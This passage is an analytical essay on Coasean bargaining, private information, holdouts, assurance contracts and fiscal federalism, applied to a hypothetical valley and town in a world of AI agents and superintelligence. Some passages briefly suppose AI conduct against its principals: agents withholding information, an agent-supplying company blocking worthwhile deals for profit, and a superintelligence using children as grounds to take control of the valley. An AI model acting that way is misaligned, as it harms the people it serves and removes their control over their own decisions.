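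### An efficient outcome need not be the same outcome

The theorem combines two claims. One is efficiency, meaning that bargainers make every deal that would benefit both sides. The other is invariance, meaning that people end up doing the same thing no matter who starts with the right. Efficiency can hold without invariance.

To see this, suppose the filter and the sealed windows are not available. The smoke costs the town 80 a year. If the valley has the right to burn, its people want at least 150 a year to give up their fires, so the town's best offer is too low and the fires burn. If the town has the right to stop the smoke, the valley's people can raise only 60 a year to buy permission, which is too little, and the fires go out. The law therefore decides whether the valley keeps its fires, even though neither side has missed a good deal.

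Part of the gap between 60 and 150 is a wealth effect, since people's wealth limits how much they can pay but not how much they can refuse. Krier gives the reverse case of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a factory because he needs cash now. The rest may be the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand far more for giving up a right than they would pay to get it. Krier leaves open whether an AI agent should correct this tendency or reproduce it. An agent that corrected it would bargain for its client's idealized preference rather than her actual one.

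In notes published in 1988, Coase argued that wealth effects are usually too small to matter. People pay less for ranching land if ranchers are liable, so the price already reflects the rule. He allowed that rights nobody had recognised before could be different, and that a change as large as the abolition of slavery would matter. A superintelligence could create many new rights that land prices had not reflected, such as a right not to be persuaded by a machine or a claim to a galaxy.

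The gap between what people would demand to give up a right and what they could pay to get it is probably widest for choices inside the protected zone. A farmer might refuse life extension no matter how much she was offered, but if outsiders had the right to treat her, she could pay them no more than she owned to leave her alone. The zone therefore has to give her the right to refuse before any bargaining begins.

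### What people expect AI agents to do

Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an AI agent that negotiates for them based on their preferences. If your child has asthma, your agent announces a high price for driving a diesel truck down your street. The truck's agent works out whether to pay you and your neighbours or take another route. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to zero. An agent could take into account that its client tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. A developer's offer would have to satisfy every homeowner.

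Agents could also organise people who are now too scattered to act together. In one of Krier's examples, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition in a nanosecond and name a single price. Automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed, would replace much of the work of courts. Krier proposes that the state give poorer people a basic agent, much as it provides public defenders.

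Krier limits the scheme in two ways. First, agents can trade rights, but they can't decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier regards that as a collective choice, and would begin with existing law and change it democratically. Second, some risks can't be settled by bargaining. Krier leaves it to the state, for example, to stop a person who means to release a deadly pathogen.

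Bargaining also needs someone to enforce the deals. Krier cites what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem problem, in which a ruler can't credibly promise to keep a deal because no outside body can enforce it. Krier expects many specialised agents rather than a single AI in charge of everything. If one superintelligence did control the courts and the police, any deal between it and the valley would depend entirely on the superintelligence's good faith.

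In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) examine AI agents in ordinary markets and do not consider superintelligence. They expect agents to cut the costs of searching, negotiating and enforcing contracts, partly because an agent can conduct many negotiations at once and continue them for months. Some market designs that economists like in theory would become practical, including matching schemes in which people rank thousands of options. They consider the overall effect on welfare an open question.

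One of their worries is congestion. When AI makes it almost effortless to send a tailored job application, employers receive so many that they struggle to find the right person. A reader of Krier's essay made a similar point, that some transaction costs are useful because bearing them shows that a person really cares. Someone who spends an evening at a meeting about the valley's smoke is probably bothered by it. If agents could file complaints with no effort from the people they represent, everyone within a hundred miles might claim that the smoke bothers them.

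### Not knowing what the other side would accept

Even when communication is easy, people may not be honest about what they would accept. Suppose a household in the valley has the right to light a fire, and a neighbour in the town wants to pay it not to. The fire is worth between 0 and 1 to the household, and stopping it is worth between 0 and 1 to the neighbour. All amounts are equally likely, and each side knows only its own. A deal would benefit both whenever the neighbour's figure is higher, which happens half the time. If they made every such deal, their expected combined gain would be 1/6.

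Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every mutually beneficial deal if neither side knows what the deal is worth to the other, both pursue their own interests, both are free to stay out and no outsider adds money. A household that would accept 0.4 has a reason to hold out for more, and the neighbour has a reason to offer less than the deal is worth to him. Sometimes both hold out, and a deal that would have benefited them both falls through.

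The best procedure makes a deal only when the neighbour's figure is higher by at least 1/4. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, gives the results:

| | All worthwhile deals | Best possible procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 50% | 28% |
| Expected gain | 1/6 (0.167) | 9/64 (0.141) |

People therefore miss about 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the possible gain, because the missed deals are the least valuable ones.

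A simple game achieves this result. Both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the neighbour's offer is at least as high as the household's demand. In equilibrium, a household with a figure of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, while a neighbour with a figure of 0.6 offers about 0.48. They therefore make no deal, although a deal would have gained them 0.2 in total.

Faster negotiation wouldn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on how long negotiation takes or how much it costs. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, therefore treats private information itself as a fundamental transaction cost.

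AI agents could still help people who bargain badly. In this game, Crawford finds that people who assume the other side names prices at random demand too much and make a deal only 12.5% of the time. People who expect such opponents make concessions and reach a deal 35% of the time, more often than perfectly calculating players do. So agents that calculated perfectly would more than double the first group's deals and slightly reduce the second's.

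The theorem applies only when it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile. If everyone knows that the smoke costs the town at least 60 and the filter costs at most 40, a fixed price of 50 always works. The two sides could still fail to agree on how to share the gain. The economist Paul Samuelson thought this could happen even between rational people. Coase agreed that it couldn't be ruled out, but expected it to be rare, because people who can't agree on prices never buy or sell anything and usually have no income. That is a good reason to expect most sales to go through, but a weaker reason to expect a deal between the valley and the town, because neither can find another neighbour to deal with.

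### An AI that reads preferences

If a neutral AI could see both figures, it could propose the midpoint whenever a deal was worthwhile, and the household and its neighbour would get the full 1/6. Krier suggests protecting privacy with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. These could hide the household's figure from the neighbour, but Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof already covers confidential reports to a mediator, and people can still lie in those. An AI would have to check the reports against people's behaviour or their brains.

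A loyal agent wouldn't solve the problem either. It may know exactly what its client would accept, but Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents may withhold information to get better prices. To solve it, the AI would have to serve neither side, and people would have to let it examine them even though it didn't represent them.

That would take away much of their privacy. To work out how much a woman would accept to put up with smoke, an AI might need to know about her health, her fears and her opinion of the valley. Shahidi and colleagues warn that companies could infer a pregnancy from late-night browsing and vitamin purchases, then offer the woman a lower salary. The gains would also shift if only one side could read the other's mind. If only the town could, it would offer the valley 31 for the filter instead of 55. Many people would probably give up a sixth of the gains from bargaining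 to keep their thoughts private, and people in the valley, who refuse even AI advice, almost certainly would.

A subsidy can produce the full gain without mind-reading. The neighbour pays whatever figure the household reports, and the household receives whatever figure the neighbour reports. If the household reports 0.4 and the neighbour reports 0.6, the neighbour pays 0.4, the household gets 0.6, and an outsider pays the remaining 0.2. Neither side can improve its own price by lying. The outsider pays 1/6 on average, which equals the entire gain from the deals, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy works. The money goes to the two parties, so it isn't wasted, and a superintelligence with vast resources could easily afford it. But the household and its neighbour could conspire to report 0 and 1 and split a subsidy of 1, so somebody would have to watch for fraud.

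An intermediary that wants a profit does the opposite. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, the most profitable broker allows a deal only when the two figures differ by at least 1/2. Deals then happen one time in eight, the total gain falls by half to 1/12, and the broker keeps half of that. A company that supplied everyone's agents could therefore earn more by blocking good deals.

### Holdouts

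Most spillovers affect more than two parties. Suppose the smoke reaches 1,000 townspeople, each of whom loses 0.08 and has a right to clean air. With no filter available, the valley needs everyone's permission. The fires are worth 100 and the total loss is 80, so a deal would leave 20 to share. But if everyone asks for 0.11, the total comes to 110, which is more than the fires are worth, and the deal fails.

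Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price. A member who exaggerates risks ending up with nothing. This should work fairly well when people suffer equally. But if one townsman has asthma and needs 0.5, paying everyone 0.5 would cost 500. Paying only him the higher price would avoid that expense but give everyone a reason to claim asthma.

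Bargaining is harder in larger groups. Around 1990 the economists Rafael Rob, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that, under very mild conditions, when each person's valuation is private, the chance that a group takes a worthwhile collective action falls towards zero as the group grows.

### Free riders and assurance contracts

If the valley has the right to burn, the townspeople have to raise 30 for the filter, and anyone who doesn't contribute still breathes the clean air. One possible solution is an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay only if enough others promise too.

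Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) analyses these contracts as a way to fund things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for them. In the model, N people decide simultaneously whether to sign. If at least a share q of them sign, each signer pays $1 and $qN goes to the shared good, with any payments beyond that amount achieving nothing. If too few sign, nobody pays. Each person values a dollar spent on the shared good at m times a dollar spent on themselves, where m is less than 1.

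If the contract succeeds, a signer gains mqN − 1 and a non-signer gains mqN, so everyone would rather that others signed. In equilibrium, each person signs with the probability that makes the others indifferent between signing and not signing:

$$\Pr[X = qN-1]\,(mqN-1) = \Pr[X \ge qN]$$

Here X is the number of other people who sign. The left side is the chance that one more signature decides the outcome, multiplied by what the signer then gains. The right side is the chance that enough others have signed already, in which case the signer wastes a dollar.

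With 1,000 people, a threshold of 90% and m at 1%, each person has about an 89.5% chance of signing, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people and m at 0.1%, it succeeds 99% of the time. If m is only 0.001%, the contract almost always fails, even though success would give each person a $900 benefit for $1. (The paper puts the chance of success at 0.001%, but its own equation gives about 0.1%.) By that equation, a contract among 100 million people has an even chance of success only if the benefit is nearly $3,800 per dollar paid.

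The filter falls far short of that. If 900 of the 1,000 townspeople must sign, each signer pays 0.033 to save 0.08. By the same reasoning, the contract would succeed less than once in a million attempts.

This result assumes that everyone reasons alike and signs with the same probability. In other equilibria, exactly 900 particular people sign because each knows that the filter depends on their signature. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) point out that efficient equilibria exist when the good is all or nothing, as a filter is. AI agents might help by choosing the 900 by lot and telling them that the deal fails unless they all pay.

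Such a deal is easily broken, though, because all 900 must sign. If each is 99% likely to sign, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 8,500, rising to 91% if each is 99.99% likely. Forethought accepts that unanimous contracts might work among perfectly rational agents whose preferences are easy to read. Bad predictions about people are therefore a large part of the problem, and a superintelligence might make far fewer of them.

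Forethought also considers dominant assurance contracts, which pay signers a small sum if the contract fails. This makes signing slightly more attractive, but people can still hope that others will fund the good without them. Forethought adds that the economists Saijo and Yamato proved that no voluntary scheme can guarantee that everyone contributes to a good from which nobody can be excluded. Their proof covers only some kinds of one-round scheme, so a scheme with several rounds might do better.

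When people can opt out of bargaining, the outcome can be inefficient even if bargaining itself works well. In the model in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson 1997), people first decide whether to take part, and then only the participants bargain. The model has an efficient equilibrium, but even very small transaction costs could eliminate it, so making deals almost free may not be enough to secure efficiency. When Hong and Lim (2016) tested this in an experiment, players fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, especially in larger groups.

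### Changing one's values to avoid paying

Accurate prediction gives people a new way to free ride. Suppose the organiser of a contract asks for money only from people who care about the good. Someone who expects this could change their values so that they stop caring. The organiser would then leave them out, and they would get what they originally wanted for free while the others paid. If everyone who cares did this, no one would be left to pay for the good.

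Forethought suggests that the organiser could commit in advance to including everyone who has ever cared. Changing one's values would then make the deal fail, so nobody would have a reason to change them. But people might commit to the change before the organiser commits to the rule, and both sides would race to commit first. Forethought thinks this problem may have no solution.

The danger is greater for moral wishes than for physical harm. Someone who stops caring whether a distant forest survives loses nothing in their daily life, but a townswoman who stops minding the smoke still breathes it, so free riding this way would harm her health. She could pretend not to mind, but an AI that can read values well enough to create the problem could presumably tell that she was pretending.

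Forethought concludes that taxation is currently the best way to pay for such goods. For example, a tax of 0.03 per person would pay for the filter and save the average townsperson 0.08. Anyone who enjoys the smell of woodsmoke would have to pay too, which is a real but small imposition.

### Nuisances begun in order to be paid to stop

Coase noticed that if people will pay to end a nuisance, others may start one for the money. In one of his examples, a strip of land would produce crops worth $10 but cost $11 to farm, so nobody would normally plant it. But if a rancher's cattle would trample the whole crop and he is liable for the damage, the farmer can threaten to plant it and claim $10. The farmer would lose only $1 by doing so, and the rancher may therefore pay him to leave the strip alone. Similarly, a rancher who isn't liable might enlarge his herd to get a bigger payment for reducing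 it. Coase regarded such manoeuvres as preliminaries to an agreement, and thought they affected people's incomes but not how they finally used the land.

That may be true of two neighbours who will settle once, but it is less reassuring when anyone can join in. A stranger could buy a field beside the town and set up a pit for burning tyres. The pit would cost him 5 a year and bring in nothing, but its smoke would cost the town 80, so he could offer to close it for 50. The town would be better off paying, but the next year ten more people could buy fields to demand the same payment.

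Transaction costs partly protect towns from extortion, because nobody gains from threatening a town that can't organise a payment. Easy bargaining removes that protection, and AI could also find out exactly what would annoy each town most. Groups with opposed values might even threaten one another over what they do with distant galaxies.

One way to stop this is to ask what a person would do if nobody could pay him. The people in the valley would burn wood anyway, but the stranger wouldn't burn tyres, so he should get nothing. A court can find it hard to tell such cases apart. A superintelligence might judge better, but only by examining people's motives.

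Another way is to make anyone who starts a new nuisance buy permission first. But people who suffer from nuisances can be opportunists too. Someone could build a clinic for lung patients against the valley's fence and ask for money to move it. Coase discusses a London confectioner who had used one of his noisy machines for more than sixty years when a doctor built a consulting room against his kitchen. The doctor won a court order to stop the machines. Nothing suggests that the doctor wanted to be bought off, but the rule would have rewarded one who did. Protecting whoever was there first would deal with both the tyre pit and the clinic, but it would favour old uses of land over new ones, however valuable the new ones are.

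Refusing life extension could also become a way to make money. If distressed outsiders had to bargain with the man who refuses treatment, he could pretend to refuse and wait for offers. If their distress didn't count as a spillover, they could still give him money, but no official scheme would collect payments for him, and nobody could charge him for their distress.

### People who can't bargain, or won't

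Some people affected by a spillover can't take part in a deal. In Krier's example of the child with asthma, the parent's agent sets the price of diesel fumes. If a truck's operator pays to drive through, the parent gets the money, but the child breathes the fumes. People not yet born can't help pay for a filter that will protect them, and a person killed in an accident can't collect compensation. An agent could represent them, but someone else would have to tell it what they want.

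The valley's adults can bargain but refuse to use AI. They could send human negotiators, who would need weeks to consider an offer that the town's agents had worked out in a second. If the system treated their silence as consent, they would lose rights without noticing. If it assigned them an agent they hadn't asked for, its guesses about their wishes would replace their own decisions. A safer rule is that silence changes no one's rights and offers to the valley stay open for months. Under this rule, if the valley has the right to burn, the town may have to keep breathing smoke until someone in the valley is willing to discuss a filter.

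## Assigning each decision to the group its effects reach

When a spillover reaches people who can't bargain with the chooser, the boundary rule gives the choice to a larger group. If that group were all of humanity, people who have never smelled the valley's smoke would decide how the valley heats its houses, just because the smoke makes the town cough. A more modest rule gives each decision to the smallest group that contains nearly everyone it affects. For the smoke, that group is the valley and the town. For a choice that affects only the chooser, it is one person, so the protected zone is the smallest case of this rule.

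In *Economics of Fiscal Federalism*, Musgrave (1971) also thought that communities should be free to differ in their public services, just as individuals should be free to spend as they like when their spending affects nobody else.

### Fiscal equivalence and the decentralization theorem

The economist Mancur Olson named the rule for public services in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969). As von Hagen (2002) explains in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, it requires the area that benefits from a policy to match the area of the government that runs and pays for it. Under the rule, for example, a town should run its own street lights and a country should run its own army. If the government covers too small an area, it ignores its policy's effects on neighbours. If it covers too large an area, people vote on and pay for policies that don't reach them.

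Fiscal equivalence doesn't favour small governments as such. The economist Wallace Oates argued for them in 1972 with his decentralization theorem, which assumes that central provision saves no money and that there are no spillovers. Under those assumptions, people are at least as well off when each community gets the level of a service that is efficient for it as when every community gets the same level, and they are usually better off because communities want different things.

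With spillovers, the comparison can go either way. Suppose the valley and the town both spray against mosquitoes, which fly between them. If a community sprays an amount $g$ and its neighbour sprays $h$, the community's payoff is

$$a g - \frac{g^2}{2} + s h.$$

Here $a$ is how much the community values a unit of its own spraying, $g^2/2$ is the cost, and $s$ is what it gains from each unit its neighbour sprays. The valley's $a$ is 2 and the town's is 6.

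A community that considers only itself sprays until $g = a$, so the valley sprays 2 and the town 6. But each unit is also worth $s$ to the neighbour, so the best levels for the two together are $2+s$ and $6+s$. Missing the best level by $d$ means a loss of $d^2/2$. Both communities fall short by $s$, so the total loss from choosing separately is $s^2$.

Now suppose a central government must set one level for both. The best single level is $4+s$, which is 2 too high for the valley and 2 too low for the town. The resulting loss is 2 in each place, or 4 in total, however large the spillover is. Local choice is therefore better when $s$ is below 2.

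| Spillover $s$ | Separate choice | One uniform level | Best level for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| 1 | 28 | 25 | 29 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 40 |
| 3 | 44 | 49 | 53 |

Harmful spillovers up to the same size work the same way, except that each community does too much instead of too little. Other models can give different results. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) finds that larger spillovers can favour local choice if communities left to themselves would spend more than the centre.

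### The subsidiarity test in European law

European Union law has a version of the rule, called subsidiarity. The European Committee of the Regions' *Guide on Subsidiarity* (2024) reproduces the test in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union. Outside the areas reserved to it, the Union may act only if member states can't "sufficiently" achieve the proposed action's objectives, whether nationally, regionally or locally. The Union must also be able to achieve them better because of the action's scale or effects.

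The economic rule assigns powers according to where their effects fall. The legal test applies to powers that the member states have already given the Union, and determines whether the Union may use them in a particular case. It also sets a lower standard for local government, since, as von Hagen points out, doing a task satisfactorily is a much weaker standard than doing it optimally. In the mosquito example with $s$ at 1, separate choice achieves 28 of a possible 29. A lawyer might well call that sufficient, while an economist would look for a way to gain the missing 1. There is no formula for deciding what is sufficient, and the European Commission describes the test as essentially political.

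The legal test is weak in the valley's case because it starts from an objective. If the objective is clean air in the town, the test works much as an economist would want. If the objective is for everybody to live to 200, the valley's refusal makes it unachievable locally, and the test would allow central action even though the refusal affects nobody outside. A superintelligence would also pass the second half of the test almost automatically, since it could do nearly everything better. A subsidiarity rule for a superintelligence would therefore have to accept only objectives that concern effects on others.

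### A centre that can tailor its decisions

In the mosquito example, the centre has to choose one level for two different places, and the centre's whole loss of 4 comes from this restriction. A centre that could set $2+s$ in the valley and $6+s$ in the town would lose nothing, and local choice would match it only when $s$ is zero.

Central governments do tailor some decisions to particular places. Von Hagen notes that West Germany's federal government provided more intensive defence in the east of the country, where the Soviet threat was closest. In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, Oates (2002) accepted that a fully informed central government could adjust every service to every place. He thought this unlikely because central agencies don't know what each place wants, and because political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give some places more than others.

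AI weakens the first of these reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI turns local know-how into data that a centre can copy, and lets the centre process far more of it. They give the example of Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters in the 1980s used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples, based on forecasts of that shop's customers. The managers' job was to carry out these plans.

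Seabright (1996), in *Accountability and decentralisation in government*, distinguished fitting a policy to a place from letting the place decide, a distinction the cookie shops also illustrate. He pointed out that a central government could learn what people want by offering different services in different places and watching where they settle, without giving any place power over anything. A superintelligence could likewise fit its policies to the valley perfectly without letting the valley decide anything.

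Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, that knowledge can also flow to local decision-makers. A restaurant owner with a good AI could forecast demand as well as a chain's headquarters does, and might no longer need the chain. That would make local decisions more competent, but a well-informed town would still have no reason of its own to spray for the valley's benefit. Knowledge supplied by AI would also do little for a valley that refuses AI advice.

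A centre that tailors also has to choose which preferences to tailor to. Suppose there is no spillover, and the superintelligence works out that the valley would value spraying at 6 instead of 2 if it were better informed. The valley's own choice of 2 loses 8 when judged by its idealized preferences, and raising the level to 6 loses the same amount when judged by its actual ones. The theorem works with either value of $a$, so it supports a protected zone only if actual preferences are already the measure of success.

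### What could still favour local choice

A centre that can tailor its decisions to each community may still make mistakes. If it misses each community's best level by $e$, it loses $e^2$, while local choice loses $s^2$, so local choice is better whenever the centre's error is larger than the spillover. Even a small error is enough when a decision hardly affects outsiders, but when it affects them a lot, the centre would have to be badly wrong, which a superintelligence might seldom be. Distance could also favour local choice. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that rovers on Mars must act on their own because signals from Earth take too long, and a settlement in another galaxy would wait millions of years for an answer.

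Accountability matters even if every place wants the same policy. Seabright observes that people may know a policy has made them worse off without being able to prove it in court. Voters can still punish the government for it, which no constitutional rule could do. He defines a government's accountability to a region as the chance that the region's own welfare decides whether the government is re-elected. The valley can dismiss its own council, but in a world election its 10,000 votes would almost never change the result.

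Seabright's argument assumes that rulers need an incentive to serve people. A superintelligence with reliably good motives would not need one, but people in the valley may be unable to check its motives or vote it out. This seems a strong reason to leave decisions with bodies that people can still dismiss, at least until there is a better check.

Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, assume that central government can treat districts differently and still find a case for local choice, based on how central politics works. Sharing the cost of local projects can lead districts to build ones that are worth less than they cost. Suppose a footbridge costs 10 and is worth 7 to the district that gets it. No district would pay for one alone. If two districts split every bill, each pays only 5 towards its own bridge and wants it built. They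 build both, and each pays 10 in total for a bridge worth 7.

A legislature may approve local projects that cost more than they are worth, either for every district or only for the districts of a bare majority, which makes the others pay. Voters can make this worse by electing representatives who favour more spending than they do. Local choice can therefore do better when spillovers are small, even if all districts have the same preferences. Large spillovers reduce the conflict between districts, because each benefits from its neighbours' projects. These objections apply to legislatures more than to central decision-making in general. A superintelligence that compared costs with benefits would not build these projects, but one that took orders from an assembly of districts might.

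Finally, people may value making a decision themselves, whatever the result. If the valley and the town each value this at 1, and $s$ is 1, local choice loses 1 through the spillover and gains 2, so it beats even a perfect centre. If $s$ is 3, it loses 9 and still gains only 2. Better AI weakens this reason for local choice less than it weakens the others. For instance, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think people may still want a human judge to pass sentence even when AI could do it as well.

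### Every decision has its own map

The rule is hard to apply because different decisions affect different people. The valley's smoke reaches the town, a dam would affect farms downstream, and an infectious disease could reach anyone. Von Hagen describes a proposal by the economists Frey and Eichenberger to give each service its own government, so that the borders for schools don't have to match those for universities.

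A valley farmer might then belong to a dozen bodies with overlapping borders, each with its own votes and taxes. Their decisions would interfere with one another. For example, the body in charge of smoke might ban wood fires. The valley may then need a dam to generate electricity, which would affect farms downstream that had no vote on the ban. AI could make it much easier to run so many bodies, but residents would still have to attend all the meetings.

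Sometimes a rough measure of spillovers is good enough. Seabright gives the example of company mergers in Europe. From 1990, a merger's estimated spillovers determined whether the European authorities or a national government had power over it. The estimate depended on how much of the companies' turnover came from outside their home country. This method sorts cases one at a time and doesn't require a new government for each.

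"Nearly everyone" should also be measured by share of the harm rather than by number of people. Suppose the smoke does 0.08 units of harm a year to each of 1,000 townspeople, and 0.000004 units to each of a million people further away. The town then suffers 95% of the harm but contains only about a thousandth of the people harmed. Counting people would give the decision to a group made up mostly of those who barely notice the smoke.

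A group that includes everyone affected can still decide badly. In a joint vote, the valley's 10,000 people could always outvote the 1,000 townspeople who breathe their smoke. If the town had 100,000 people instead, it could vote to put out the fires even when they benefited the valley more than the smoke harmed the town. A group made up of two communities of unequal size needs some way to weigh what each has at stake, unless they can agree on a deal.

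A group can also exploit its own members. *Fiscal Equivalence*, an article on local police and courts, warns that when a justice system benefits some people more than others, local funding can tempt officials to raise money from the people they are supposed to serve. The valley's council could do this to the 3,000 who want life extension, by fining them for minor offences.

### Correcting a spillover without moving the decision

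A central government can often correct a spillover and leave the decision where it is. In the mosquito example, it could pay each community $s$ for every unit it sprays. Each community would then choose $a+s$ in its own interest, and that level is best for both. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe such payments, called matching grants, as the standard remedy, with higher rates for larger spillovers. For harmful effects, the equivalent is a tax. A tax equal to the harm from the smoke would lead the valley to fit its filter while leaving it free to decide how to heat its houses.

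To set a grant, the centre needs to know the size of the spillover but not what each community wants. If it sets the rate wrong by $e$, the loss is $e^2$, so any rate above zero and below $2s$ is better than no grant. Human governments have still found it difficult to set grants this way. Von Hagen warns that communities may misreport their costs and spillovers, and cites research by Robert Inman, who found only a very weak link between spillovers and the size of federal grants in the United States.

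A superintelligence could probably measure spillovers much better. But if it knows enough to choose the best level for each place, it also knows enough to set the right grant, which would give the same result without the superintelligence taking over the decision. The tailoring objection therefore shows that a superintelligence could safely be given many decisions, but it shows a need to do so in far fewer cases.

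Grants and taxes come too late for a disaster that nobody can undo, and they don't work on people who ignore money. A large enough tax can also take a decision away in practice. If refusing life extension cost ten years' income, few people in the valley could afford to. The tax should equal the harm to others that counts, which is zero for an ordinary refusal.

A minimum standard is cruder. If $s$ is no more than 4 and the centre requires at least $2+s$ of spraying, the valley does the right amount but the town still chooses 6, so the total loss falls from $s^2$ to $s^2/2$. *Tobin Meets Oates* finds that a central minimum with local additions also works best in a range of cases where people care whether others get enough of a service. But those are external preferences, and outsiders could use them to demand a minimum amount of life extension in the valley, so a minimum should be based only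 on spillovers.

### Krier's nested layers

Krier proposes a layered design for AI agents, which he compares to Russian dolls. The outermost layer is the law, which stops an agent from helping its user commit fraud, hire a killer or obtain materials for a bioweapon. Within the law, the company that provides the agent sets its own terms, and may refuse topics it thinks would damage its brand. Within those terms, users can adjust the agent to their own values. Krier says there could be more layers.

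The law and the user fit the rule fairly well. A bioweapon could kill anyone, so no user should have the final say over it, while the way an agent manages somebody's diary mostly affects that person. The provider fits poorly because it can refuse to help with a choice that concerns only the user, even though it isn't a group of affected people. Krier relies on competition to solve this, since he expects changing providers to take almost no money or effort. That works if there are many providers, but if one superintelligence served everybody, its terms would amount to a second set of laws that nobody had voted for.

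The design also has no layer that covers just the valley and the town. National law covers millions of people the smoke never reaches, and if a border runs between the two communities, neither country's law covers both. Krier would leave most such matters to bargaining between agents. Krier would settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by giving each person an equal vote, but somebody would still have to decide who belongs to the neighbourhood.

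A more serious problem is that each layer limits only the layers inside it. The law can stop a user from harming strangers, but nothing in the nesting stops it from overruling her about her own life. A protected zone has to limit the law as well. Krier expects the state to go on enforcing constitutional rights, and a right to refuse treatment could be that limit. People in the valley would depend on that right more than anyone, because they have no agents and couldn't rely on competition between providers to protect them.

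## Children, future people and created minds inside a zone

A right to refuse treatment protects an adult in the valley who refuses it for herself. If she refuses it for her eight-year-old son, she is deciding about someone else's body. The town loses nothing by her decision, apart from some people's distress, so for outsiders it is as private as her own refusal. But the decision is other-regarding because it affects her son. A rule that treated the valley's 10,000 people as one chooser would not account for this effect on him.

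### Mill on power over other people

Mill excluded children from the harm principle, but he did not give their parents unlimited authority over them. In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, he wrote that a person's freedom in his own concerns does not extend to decisions he makes for someone else, even if he treats that person's concerns as his own. He complained that public opinion treated a man's children as if they were literally part of him.

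Mill's main example was schooling. He wanted the state to examine every child each year and to fine fathers whose children couldn't read. He didn't want it to run most of the schools, because he thought a general state education would mould everyone alike. On religion and politics, examiners could ask children what various people believe and on what grounds, but not which belief is true.

This would suit the valley well. Examiners could make sure that every twelve-year-old knows what life extension does and knows that the side effect her parents fear does not exist, but they couldn't mark her down for thinking that eighty years of life is enough.

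Mill would have tolerated Mormon polygamy as long as people could leave. He knew that custom had shaped the women's consent by teaching them to think marriage "the one thing needful", so that many preferred sharing a husband to having none. He still considered these marriages as voluntary as any other, and thought outsiders should not step in unless the women asked for help. But a girl of eight can't leave, and she can't ask for help if she has never heard of another way to live. Freedom to leave is a good reason to tolerate what adults do only if they learned enough as children to use it.

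### The right to an open future

In 1980 Feinberg proposed that children have a "right to an open future". Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that Feinberg thought that for each right an adult has to choose for himself, a child has a matching right that others must save for her until she grows up. For example, a baby can't yet walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate in advance her right to do so.

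Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, tests the idea on *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Barbara, who was 15, had no right to make decisions about her education.

However, every upbringing closes some futures. Millum imagines a father who declines to have his baby daughter baptised, although a local sect admits only people baptised as infants. He also imagines a mother who takes a job in a new city, where her son's school offers no music lessons. Both parents close off something an adult has a right to do, yet neither seems to violate a child's rights. The town closes futures too, since a child who grows up there will never know what it is like to belong to a community where everyone expects to die at about eighty.

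In *No right to an open future*, Millum accepts that children have a claim to a reasonable range of options, but he thinks Feinberg's argument gives no way to tell which ones. He concludes that the child's interests and other, uncontroversial rights can justify whatever is sound in such claims. That seems right, although whether a decision keeps the child's options open is still a useful test when the decision can wait until the child is old enough to make it.

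### Whether to treat a valley child

Whether life extension can wait depends on when it works and whether people can stop it.

| | She can stop later | It is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Works at any age | Wait until she can decide | Wait until she can decide |
| Works only if begun in childhood | Begin, and let her stop as an adult | One future closes either way |

Delaying life extension keeps a child's options open only if she survives childhood. Feldman (2021), in *Vaccination and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, argues that children may have a right to vaccination. By the same reasoning, the valley's parents have a much weaker case for refusing a cure for a fatal childhood illness than for delaying life extension.

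Openness doesn't settle the bottom right-hand case. The debate over improving children's mental abilities has a similar problem. *Beyond an Open Future* (2017) points out that supporters and opponents both say their side keeps the child's future open.

The decision then has to depend on the child's interests. If she has the treatment, she may outlive all her friends and feel that she no longer belongs in the valley, but without it she loses centuries of life that she can never get back. The case for treating her looks stronger, because a treated woman can still farm, marry and stay. Treating every child might end the valley's way of life within a generation, but the elders' wish to preserve it is largely a wish about how other people live.

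A child can't bargain with her parents, so the boundary rule sends such cases to a wider body. If that body is a superintelligence acting on idealized preferences, it could use the children as a reason to take control of the valley. Its power should therefore cover only grave losses that the child couldn't undo as an adult. Her parents would still choose her language, religion and chores.

### What an infant would want

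Yudkowsky thought it could go badly wrong if a superintelligence tried to avoid imposing other people's wishes on an infant by working out what she herself would want if she were wiser. A six-month-old doesn't want to become a human adult, and her mind may not be complex enough to want what adults would call rescue. An AI that extrapolated her wishes alone might turn her into a kind of super-infant instead of letting her grow into a human adult. This was one of his reasons for starting from the volition of humankind as a whole, which includes adults' wishes for children.

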